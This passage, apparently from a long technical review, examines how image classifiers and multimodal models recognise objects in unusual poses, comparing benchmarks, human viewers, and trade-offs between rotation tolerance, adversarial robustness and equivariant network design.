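Noisy Student's L2 network did better on ObjectPose than SWAG, a group of three networks pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures with hashtags as labels. The amount of data doesn't explain this result, since SWAG had twelve times as much. SWAG also had about the same ImageNet accuracy as L2, and two of its networks have more parameters. Abbas and Deny suggest that augmentation explains the difference. Noisy Student's training distorts each picture with operations picked at random from a list of 14, which includes rotations, shears and shifts, while SWAG's training only crops and mirrors the pictures.

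The explanation is plausible, but this pair can't prove it because the two models also differ in architecture, image source and labelling method. The 14 operations include changes of colour and contrast, so even a benefit from augmentation might not come from rotation. B7 also had the same augmentation as L2 but was less robust. The abstract of Abbas and Deny's paper lists augmentation among the design choices that made little difference overall. Retraining L2 with rotation removed from the list would test the explanation directly.

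### One network on three kinds of rotation

Testing a single network on several kinds of rotation avoids these problems, because its data, size and training stay the same. Abbas and Deny compared image rotation, in-plane rotation of the object over an upright background, and out-of-plane rotation. The Noisy Student networks were very robust to image rotation, less robust to in-plane rotation, and least robust to out-of-plane rotation. Accuracy was lowest when the object had turned 90 degrees in depth.

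Rotation augmentation may have increased Noisy Student's advantage on turned pictures, and this pattern is what one would expect if it helped with little else. But something else must contribute to the ordering, because SWAG's networks also did better on image rotation than on in-plane rotation, and they were trained without rotation augmentation.

The background also affects accuracy. Weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright, and their accuracy fell when Abbas and Deny rotated only the background. Presumably these networks had been using the background to help identify the object, such as a street to identify a bus. Rotating the background didn't affect the strongest networks when the object was upright, but their accuracy on unusual poses rose when a grey background replaced the natural one. For them, an upside-down bus above an upright street seems to be harder to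 recognize than an upside-down bus alone. So some of their loss of accuracy on in-plane rotation comes from the conflict between object and scene, which no amount of training on rotated whole pictures would remove.

The low point at 90 degrees may be related to changes in outline. A truck on its roof has roughly the same outline as an upright truck, but a truck standing on its nose does not. Cooper and colleagues found that networks performed well on new views with nearly the same silhouette as a familiar one. Abbas and Deny did not test this explanation.

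Some of L2's remaining errors would be hard for anyone to avoid, such as labelling a hammerhead shark as a tiger shark when the head was hidden or barely visible. Others look like real failures of recognition, including labelling a tank as a shield and a cannon as a harp. L2 labelled all 100 poses of a forklift correctly, so how often it fails depends heavily on the object.

### Several changes at once

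Turning an object about three axes at once lowered accuracy by 6 to 16.5 points more than turning it about one. When Abbas and Deny also made the objects smaller, the total drop from upright views ranged from 24.5 to 78.2 points, and the best network got 75% of the pictures right. Much of the largest drops must come from the smaller size, which badly affected most networks even when the objects were upright.

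A simple rule predicted the combined accuracy well for most networks:

$$P(\text{correct, turned and shrunk}) \approx P(\text{correct, turned}) \times P(\text{correct, shrunk}).$$

If a network gets 80% of turned objects and 70% of shrunken ones right, the rule gives 56% for objects that are both. By this rule, a remedy that raises accuracy on turned objects from 80% to 90% would add only 7 points to the combined score, because the network would still get many of those pictures wrong due to the objects' size.

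The same reasoning could apply to ObjectNet, which mixes pose with backgrounds and other factors. The ResNet-50 that Ruan and colleagues trained with searched viewpoints started at 36% on it. Suppose that score was the product of 70% for pose and 51% for everything else. Raising the pose factor by 20 points, to 90%, would then raise the score by only 10 points. Their method gained just 1.5 points, so multiplying the factors can't explain most of the shortfall.

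### Filmed objects

Abbas and Deny also tested the networks on about 10,000 frames from CO3D, a set of videos that workers filmed while walking around objects. The frames cover ten classes, including benches, toasters and bananas. Average accuracy was only 5.2 percentage points lower than on photographs of the same classes from ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected in a similar way to ImageNet's. Four networks trained on very large datasets did almost equally well on both.

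The smaller drop on CO3D probably reflects easier poses. Walking around a toaster shows its back but not its underside, and the toaster stays upright. Two of the four networks whose accuracy held up on CO3D were CLIP models, but they lost considerable accuracy on ObjectPose's tipped objects.

The baseline is also weaker than in ObjectPose because the two sets show different objects. CO3D's frames have a single object in the centre, which may make them easier in other ways and hide part of the drop caused by unfamiliar views. The 5.2 points are therefore a rough estimate for objects that a camera circles at home, and the 29.5 points are an estimate for objects that have fallen over or hang at odd angles.

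### How people compare

Misidentifying an overturned object is a failure only if the picture contains enough information to identify it. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested this by showing people the same pictures as the network. They rendered 51 objects without backgrounds, each in 180 random rotations, and ran EfficientNet-L2 on the images. For each object, they chose an upright view, a rotated view that the network labelled correctly and, where one existed, a rotated view that it labelled incorrectly. Each of the resulting 147 pictures came with two possible names, the right one and a wrong one taken from the network's top predictions, so random guessing would score 50%.

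Twenty-four people took the test. Half of them saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150. A flickering pattern then replaced the picture to cut short visual processing. Everyone then repeated the test without a time limit, taking two seconds per picture on average. Ollikka and colleagues gave the same choices to five image classifiers and to seven models that process both pictures and text.

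| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
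| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With enough time, people were as accurate on rotated objects as on upright ones, so nearly all the pictures contained enough information to choose between the two names. The classifiers' accuracy fell by over 30 points, which understates the difference because guessing raises low scores more than high ones. If a person or classifier recognizes the object in a share $k$ of the pictures and guesses on the rest, the accuracy is $k + (1-k)/2$. By this estimate, the classifiers recognized the object in 34% of the rotated pictures and people did in 98%.

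The choice of pictures exaggerates the difference, though. Nearly half of the rotated views were ones EfficientNet had misclassified, and networks tend to fail on the same pictures. The five classifiers averaged 54.2% on those views and 80.0% on the ones EfficientNet had got right. Ollikka and colleagues put EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses at about 14.5%. Weighting the two groups by that rate raises the classifiers' average from 67% to about 76%, still well below what people achieved on either group.

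The five classifiers had similar scores, although one was trained only on ImageNet and SWAG was trained on 3.6 billion pictures. This seems to conflict with ObjectPose, where training data made a clear difference. Selection may explain this result too, because each question offers the wrong label that a very strong network ranked highest. The questions therefore test difficult distinctions that more training pictures may not help with.

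### What the extra time does

When people saw rotated objects for 40 milliseconds, they were about as inaccurate as the classifiers. Their accuracy was almost 19 points higher at 150 milliseconds. It rose to 98.9% in an untimed test, but that rise is harder to interpret because people had already seen each picture once and could look at it with both names on the screen.

Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people use the extra time to gather more evidence or to send signals back and forth between areas of the brain. An ordinary classifier processes each picture in one pass of fixed length. They think adding feedback loops to networks might help with unusual poses, but they didn't build such a network.

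Similar accuracy doesn't mean that hurried people and classifiers recognise objects in the same way. Ollikka and colleagues compared their errors with

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which two viewers are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. Two viewers who each get 70% right should agree in this sense on 58% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 79%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The classifiers' errors matched one another's much more closely than they matched those of people with 40 milliseconds.

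The individual mistakes suggest that people rely more on overall shape and the classifiers more on details such as parts and surface patterns. All the classifiers labelled a rotated stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it from its overall shape. People in a hurry tended to mistake a jellyfish for a lampshade, which has a similar outline, but the classifiers recognised it, possibly from its surface pattern. This interpretation rests on a few examples, and testing it properly would require changing an object's surface pattern while keeping its shape.

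### Why some multimodal models did better

The two Gemini models came close to people, and five of the seven multimodal models beat SWAG by at least 9 points. A model that receives the question together with the picture might use the two candidate names to reinterpret an odd shape, as people can. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because SigLIP, like CLIP, embeds the picture without any information about the candidate names, and it still beat SWAG by 14 points. Differences in training data, such as more pictures of rotated objects or captions that describe them, could account for SigLIP's lead.

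Ollikka and colleagues also mention that Gemini's training data might have been contaminated with pictures of the 3D models, which were available online. Another wording of the question lowered Gemini's accuracy on the hardest views slightly, from 95% to 91%. All the AI models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the low scores for Claude and GPT-4o don't show how their successors would perform.

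### ObjectNet scores since 2019

Models have improved greatly on real photographs. The classifiers that Barbu and colleagues tested scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. *Perception Encoder* (2025) compares recent models trained to match pictures with captions, none of them fine-tuned on ImageNet or ObjectNet.

| Model | Parameters, image network | ImageNet | ObjectNet, 113 shared classes | ObjectNet, all 313 classes |
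|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 B/16 | 0.1 billion | 78.2% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Perception Encoder B | 0.1 billion | 78.4% | 71.9% | 58.3% |
| Perception Encoder L | 0.3 billion | 83.5% | 84.7% | 74.3% |
| InternVL-C | 5.5 billion | 83.2% | 80.6% | 67.2% |
| SigLIP 2 g-opt | 1.1 billion | 85.0% | 88.0% | 78.1% |
| Perception Encoder G | 1.9 billion | 85.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% |

The ImageNet column covers 1,000 classes and the ObjectNet column only the 113 shared ones, so a higher ObjectNet score doesn't mean that ObjectNet has become easier than ImageNet for these models. Still, at 88.2% accuracy, all the remaining difficulties in ObjectNet, including pose, together account for less than 12 points. No pose remedy described so far has had nearly as large an effect on these photographs.

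An average can still hide poor accuracy on some poses. If all of Perception Encoder G's errors fell on the quarter of the photographs with the oddest rotations, its accuracy on them would be only 53%. That is an extreme case, but the overall scores are also consistent with a milder concentration of errors.

Size alone doesn't explain the ranking. InternVL-C has about 17 times as many parameters in its image network as Perception Encoder L but scores 4 points lower on the shared classes. LiT-22B, with nearly 22 billion parameters, reached 87.6%, slightly less than the two best models in the table. Within the Perception Encoder family, G scores 16 points higher than B on ObjectNet and 7 points higher on ImageNet, but G also uses larger input images, and the two smaller models were trained partly to imitate it.

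One comparison in *Perception Encoder* bears more directly on multiview training. Its largest model trained on images alone, then on 22 million captioned videos. For each video, training averaged the embeddings of eight frames and matched the average to the caption. Frames from a moving camera can show an object from several sides, so this resembles the alignment in *Omniview-Tuning*. After the video training, accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.2% on ObjectNet and by only 0.2 points on ImageNet. However, it also rose by 1.4 points on ImageNet-A, where pose isn't the main difficulty, and the videos had unusually detailed captions. The ObjectNet gain is therefore weak evidence that the extra viewpoints helped.

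*When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) lists a higher ObjectNet score, 91.25, for a MetaCLIP model after extra training. But the paper measures mRecall rather than accuracy. The same model's mRecall on ImageNet is 95.75, which is 10 points above the best accuracy in the table, so the ObjectNet score is probably not comparable with the accuracies either.

### Stable features and recognition

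Lilova and colleagues tested seven current encoders on labelling patches of an object using stored views from other angles, which might offer another way to rank encoders for pose. With only one stored view, performance fell fastest over the first small camera movements and then levelled off. Only TIPS lost more than a tenth of its original score in a single 15-degree step, which it did at 30 degrees.

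Encoders rank very differently at outlining objects than at recognizing them. SigLIP 2's base model had the best ObjectNet score of its size in the *Perception Encoder* comparison, but it was the worst of Lilova and colleagues' seven encoders when the stored views were 30 degrees apart, scoring 0.56 for overlap against CLIP's 0.76. Most of this deficit was present even with nearby views, so it has more to do with outlining objects than with handling new angles. An encoder can recognize a sofa without being able to mark exactly which patches of the image belong to it.

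### Recognising an object and judging its rotation

Many recent studies test whether multimodal models can identify the rotation itself, which is a separate ability from recognising the rotated object. A classifier can label a mug correctly from every view without recording which way it is turned, and NOVUM recognised most objects in unusual poses but usually got the pose wrong.

*Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents OR-Bench, a benchmark built from turntable photographs of 73 products. Most of its tasks require judging how far a product has turned between two views. Twelve models averaged 87.8% accuracy when judging whether the product had turned at all, but 40.5% when classifying the turn as small, medium or large, where guessing gives 33.3%. In that classification, GPT-5.4, the newest proprietary model tested, reached 53.1% and people reached 88.9%.

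Three models that the researchers examined closely answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 91.8% of the time when asked for an exact angle. They did so even without the pictures, so this tendency comes largely from language. Yet a simple linear classifier trained on the models' internal representations estimated the size of a rotation better than the models' own answers did, so the representations contain some information about rotation that the models fail to use.

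These results do not show that the models would misidentify the products. In OR-Bench the objects stand upright and turn about a vertical axis, so most views are ordinary. People gave the exact angle only 56.5% of the time, even though they are very good at recognising rotated objects.

Canonicalisation, where a program turns a picture upright before classifying it, depends on judging rotation correctly. The figures for VMamba implied that the program must identify the right quarter turn about 79% of the time to match full-circle augmentation. In *RotBench* (2025), Qwen-2.5-VL-7B identified upright pictures 99% of the time, but pictures turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees only 51%, 5% and 9% of the time. Its average of 41% is far below the required 79%. GPT-4o, given a grid of rotations as an aid, averaged 70%, which is also too low. A small network trained only to estimate orientation might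 well do better than either.

*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a different ability, predicting the result of a rotation. The researchers showed models a string of characters and asked what it would read after a half turn. Several models read both the original and the turned picture correctly more than 95% of the time, but none correctly predicted the turned string from the original more than 6.14% of the time. The researchers used only characters that turn into other readable characters, as a 6 turns into a 9, so the turned pictures contain ordinary, upright-looking text. The high reading scores therefore aren't evidence of tolerance to rotation.

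The newest models do much better on some spatial puzzles. *AdaLoop* (2026) tests 24 kinds of visual task, including transformations and 3D views. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on its standard puzzles and 80.6% on its out-of-distribution ones, Gemini 4 Argon scored 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3% and 48.7%. Modest rotations can still lower accuracy when a model has to combine several views. In *MultiView-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83% with three unrotated views, 64% with a 23-degree rotation and 71% with a 45-degree rotation.

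These benchmarks don't test whether a model can name an overturned object, so their scores can't show whether pose failures remain. Repeating Ollikka and colleagues' test on the 2026 models would be more informative. Their pictures are public, so a fair repeat would need newly made objects that could not have appeared in any model's training data.

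## Experiments on what pose training costs

Training a network to tolerate rotation can make it worse at something else. *Omniview-Tuning* lowered accuracy on sketches, and Zhao and colleagues found that full-circle rotation augmentation made an ordinary network 1.5 points worse on upright photographs. Several other studies were designed to measure such side effects.

### Rotation and small pixel changes

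An attacker can often change a classifier's answer by altering the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. The most common version of this attack limits the change in each pixel value to $\varepsilon$, such as 8/255 of the full brightness range. Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds such changes by taking small steps that raise the classifier's loss and moving any pixel that exceeds the limit back within it. Adversarial training against this attack works like VIAT, but uses attacked pictures instead of renderings from bad viewpoints.

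Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, studied whether resistance to these attacks conflicts with tolerance to rotation. Their theory uses artificial images from two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. One pixel, $x_0$, equals $y$ with probability $p$. Each of the other $d$ pixels is a random number from a normal distribution,

$$x_t \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{2c_t\,y}{\sqrt{d}},\,1\right),$$

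where the $c_t$ form a fixed pattern of plus and minus ones. Each of these pixels is a very weak clue, but adding up all the $c_t x_t$ gives the right class about 97% of the time. A rotation leaves $x_0$ in place and moves the other pixels round in a circle. For a suitable pattern, the best classifier for upright images then gets at most 85% of the rotated ones right.

An attacker has to shift each weak pixel by only $4/\sqrt{d}$ to make the whole set look like the other class. Kamath and colleagues prove that every classifier therefore obeys

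$$A_{\text{attacked}} \le 1 - \frac{1-p}{p}\,A_{\text{rotated}},$$

where the two $A$s are its accuracies on attacked and rotated images. If $p = 0.6$, a classifier that gets 80% of rotated images right can get at most 47% right under attack. A classifier that uses only $x_0$ gets 60% in both cases, because the attack is too weak to flip that pixel.

However, their proof gives the same limit for accuracy on upright images. A network that does well on upright images is just as vulnerable even if it has no tolerance to rotation, so the theorem doesn't predict that training on more rotations makes a network easier to attack. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their theorem and the gradual trade-off they found in experiments.

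*Can we have it all?* reports experiments in which ordinary and group-convolution networks were trained on several sets of small images, with random rotations over wider and wider ranges. As the range grew, both kinds of network kept their labels more often when images were rotated but less often under PGD attacks. In its supplement, a small ordinary network trained on upright MNIST digits got about 65% of attacked digits right, compared with about 20% after training on rotations through the full circle. Conversely, adversarial training with larger pixel changes made networks less tolerant of rotation.

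The table shows results for VGG16, an ordinary convolutional network, on CIFAR-10's tiny photographs. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

| Training | Upright | Randomly rotated | Upright, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rotation | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary, full-circle rotation | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, no rotation | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Adversarial, full-circle rotation | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
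| CuSP | 65.0% | 61.4% | 36.0% |
| Full-circle rotation, then CuSP | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

Without adversarial training, rotation augmentation closes 85% of the gap on rotated pictures. It can hardly weaken the model's resistance to attacks of this strength, because the model has almost none. The conflict matters much more when the model must also withstand attacks, because adding full-circle rotation to adversarial training lowers accuracy by 12 points under attack and by 25 points on upright pictures.

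Training for adversarial robustness and rotation one after the other doesn't preserve both. When Kamath and colleagues followed adversarial training with ordinary training on rotated pictures, accuracy under attack fell to zero. When they reversed the order and used no rotation in the adversarial stage, accuracy on rotated pictures fell to 33%.

CuSP, a proposed training schedule, increases the rotations and the adversarial pixel changes together. Training starts with rotations of up to 120 degrees either way and pixel changes of up to 2/255. These limits rise as the learning rate drops, first to 150 degrees and 4/255 after 75 of the 120 passes through the data, and later to 180 degrees and 8/255. The schedule recovers about a quarter of the 12 points lost under attack and two fifths of the 25 points lost on upright pictures. Starting from a network already trained on rotated pictures helps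 a little more.

Of the schedule's two parts, raising the pixel limit gradually helps mostly with upright pictures, and widening the rotations gradually helps more with attacks. VGG16 scored 62.2% on upright pictures and 33.6% under attack when training used full-circle rotation from the start and raised only the pixel limit. It scored 58.1% and 35.6% when training fixed the pixel limit at 8/255 and widened only the rotation range.

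Getting both kinds of robustness in one network also proved hard in later work. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports that alternating between types of training improved the balance between them, but the best combined method still did worse than specialised networks in all but one setting.

According to *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (2022), training on the worst rotations that can be found raises worst-case accuracy compared with plain augmentation, which uses random rotations, but clearly lowers accuracy on unrotated pictures and average accuracy on rotated ones. An earlier paper, *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019), makes the opposite claim in its title for a method that adds a penalty to encourage invariance. The loss of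 accuracy may therefore depend on how training uses the worst rotations.

Equivariance can also help against attacks that move the picture instead of changing its pixel values. In *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), an equivariant network had an error of 6.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.9% for an ordinary one, and was far less vulnerable to rotations and shifts found by searching for ones that fool the network. Kamath and colleagues attacked pixel values, so their findings don't contradict this result.

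### Losses on individual classes

Data augmentation can raise average accuracy while sharply lowering accuracy on some classes. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50 on random crops of ImageNet photographs. They varied the minimum share of the photograph a crop could keep, from 100% down to 8%, and averaged the results of 20 networks at each setting. Allowing smaller crops raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on the class "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. For 2.6% of the classes, a statistical test ruled out, with 99% confidence, any improvement from cropping.

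Much of this damage comes from labels that name only one object per image. An ImageNet photograph of a graduate may show both a gown and a mortarboard, but only one counts as correct. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, repeated the analysis with labels that list every plausible class. The average accuracy drop on the 50 worst-affected classes shrank from 5 points to 1.

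Some real errors remain, often because cropping makes one class look like another. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to label wheels as cars. The cropping therefore needs to change for "car", even though "wheel" is the class that loses accuracy. When Kirichenko and colleagues used milder crops for the 50 classes with the largest increase in false positives, accuracy on the worst-hit classes rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, and the overall average fell by only 0.1 points. In the same comparison, Balestriero and colleagues' earlier approach of removing crops from the classes that lost accuracy lowered accuracy on the worst-hit classes to 43.0%.

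Neither study measured the effect of rotation on its own. Balestriero and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of cropping, and with weight decay and dropout, which leave the pictures unchanged. They tested colour changes and blanked-out patches only on finished networks, and they mention rotation only to remark that people rarely photograph boats upside down. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained with colour changes, with blends of two pictures, and with RandAugment, which includes rotation among many other distortions. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the question to other ways of combining pictures.

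These results therefore can't show which classes rotation augmentation harms, if any. The 1.5-point loss in Zhao and colleagues' experiment could be spread evenly over the 100 classes, or ten classes could have lost about 15 points each. Scores for each class would distinguish between these possibilities without any new training.

### When orientation matters

An equivariant network can't learn from the fact that its training photographs are upright. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proves this by looking at the training loss. For a classifier $f_\theta$ that is invariant for every setting of its weights $\theta$,

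$$L\big(f_\theta(gx),\,y\big) = L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big).$$

Turning a training picture by $g$ changes neither the loss nor its gradient, so the network learns exactly the same thing from upright pictures as from randomly turned ones. The proof also covers networks with equivariant outputs, if the loss doesn't change when the prediction and the target turn together.

Experiments so far have measured little harm from losing this information. The networks that Quiroga and colleagues trained on rotated digits lost only one or two points on upright digits, even though they had to tell sixes from nines. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on upright everyday and street scenes, the smaller equivariant network scored within a point of the ordinary one.

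Rotation invariance unavoidably hurts accuracy when the task is to report an image's orientation. If images appear equally often at each of four quarter turns, an invariant network gives the same answer for all four and is right 25% of the time.

One solution is to give the network the orientation as a separate input. *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (2025) describes functions of an object $X$ and a reference pose $Z$ that satisfy

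$$f(gX,\,gZ) = f(X,\,Z).$$

The network's answer stays the same when the object and the reference $Z$ turn together, but it can change when only the object turns. If $Z$ is the direction of gravity, for example, the network can distinguish a standing bottle from one on its side, even when the camera is tilted. This requires a reliable measurement of $Z$, such as a reading from a phone's motion sensor, which a photograph downloaded from the web doesn't include.

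### Relaxed and partial equivariance

Another solution is to make the symmetry only approximate. *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025) describes a design that adds an unconstrained part to each equivariant layer, along with a penalty that keeps the network close to equivariant. In simplified form, a layer's weights are

$$W = W_{\text{equivariant}} + \gamma\,W_{\text{free}},$$

where $\gamma = 0$ gives exact equivariance and larger values allow the network to treat upright and turned pictures differently. Earlier relaxed networks had a small advantage over strict ones, according to the same paper. It also asks whether the extra freedom could make training easier even when the final network should be perfectly equivariant.

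It is hard to decide how much freedom to give each layer. *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization* (2025) limits a quantity like $\gamma$ in each layer. Limits that are too strict reduce accuracy on partly symmetric data, and limits that are too loose leave some of the data's symmetry unused. The method therefore adjusts the limits during training, balancing how hard each limit is to meet against its effect on the main task.

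*RECON* (2025) instead estimates the usual poses separately for groups of similar inputs, which keeps sixes and nines distinct. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) relaxes the symmetry by giving the network extra information about position. The relaxed networks matched or outperformed the strict versions of five architectures and were still equivariant after training. But the only image-classification test involved shifts, and the others used 3D points, smoke and moving particles, so they don't show how relaxation would affect results on rotated photographs.

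*The Symmetry Budget* (2026) questions whether partial equivariance is usually worthwhile. Its theory covers cyclic groups, such as quarter turns, and data that depart from the symmetry in no particular pattern. Under these conditions, partial equivariance is never the best choice, because full equivariance is best below a critical number of training examples and no equivariance is best above it.

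A simplified calculation shows why a threshold can arise. Suppose the wrong symmetry adds a fixed error $b$, while the error from limited data is $v/n$ with the symmetry and a larger $V/n$ without it. The two total errors are equal when

$$b + \frac{v}{n} = \frac{V}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{V-v}{b}.$$

With $V = 50$, $v = 20$ and $b = 0.01$, the symmetric network does better up to 3,000 examples. If the symmetry is exact, $b$ is zero and the symmetric network does better at any number of examples. This could explain why Brehmer and colleagues' equivariant network kept its lead in simulated physics, where they had made the symmetry exact.

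Photographs probably don't meet the theory's main assumption, because gravity makes them break rotation symmetry in a regular way. *The Symmetry Budget* found in its experiments that partial equivariance can work best when the departures from symmetry are regular like this. A network that tolerates tilted cameras but still distinguishes up from down might therefore suit ordinary photographs. It would probably have the same weakness on overturned buses as a network trained with a limited range of rotations.

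### Recognising a real trade-off

A loss in one experiment doesn't prove that two goals conflict, because a larger, better trained or different network might do well at both. EQ-VMamba scored about 88.5% on photographs at all four right angles, so the 1.5 points that VMamba lost with augmentation can't be an unavoidable result of tolerating those turns. People are also as accurate on rotated objects as on upright ones when they have enough time, and they don't notice the pixel changes that fool networks. The conflict that Kamath and colleagues measured therefore probably comes from current networks and training methods rather than from the pictures.

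By contrast, rotation invariance does conflict with telling classes apart when rotating an image from one class produces an image from another, as with some sixes and nines. Checking the rotated training set for such pairs is a sensible first step.

Most cases are less clear. Common possible explanations for a drop in performance are a network that is too small, too little training and a badly tuned baseline. To test for size, an experimenter can train the same design at several widths, with and without rotation. If the drop shrinks towards zero as the network grows, the smaller networks lacked capacity. Kamath and colleagues' comparison of two designs gives a hint that capacity matters. With full-circle rotation added to adversarial training, VGG16 lost 25 points on upright pictures and ResNet-18 lost 18. The two networks differ in more than size, so this shows only that the drop depends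 on the network.

Training length matters too. Kamath and colleagues trained VGG16 on rotated pictures before adversarial training on rotated pictures. It scored 60.3% on upright pictures and 35.9% under attack, compared with 54.6% and 32.8% without the pretraining, and it also did better on rotated pictures. The network without pretraining had clearly not reached its best possible performance, so its losses overstate the conflict.

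Networks can learn some symmetries quickly. In *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025), Shen, Nowara and colleagues trained ordinary networks on molecular tasks with augmentation. Within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, imperfect symmetry accounted for 2% or less of the loss on new data. Any harm from pose training that persisted long after that point would need an explanation other than slow learning of the symmetry. Networks may take longer to learn symmetries from photographs, since VMamba's outputs still changed under rotation after 300 passes through the data.

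Tuning can create a false trade-off or hide a real one. Kamath and colleagues tried several combinations of angles and pixel limits for CuSP, so a fair comparison would try as many settings for plain adversarial training with rotation. Beating random augmentation in the worst case is also weak evidence for a new architecture. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) found that random augmentation gives relatively little protection against rotations and shifts found by searching for errors, while training on bad cases and combining predictions from several altered copies of an image give much more.

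*Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, calls for more side-by-side comparisons of augmentation and built-in equivariance. A useful comparison on photographs would train networks with and without built-in equivariance, at several sizes and for several training times. It would vary the share of rotated training pictures from none to all and repeat each run from different random starting points. Plotting accuracy on upright pictures against accuracy on rotated ones would show whether better training raises both or only trades one for the other.
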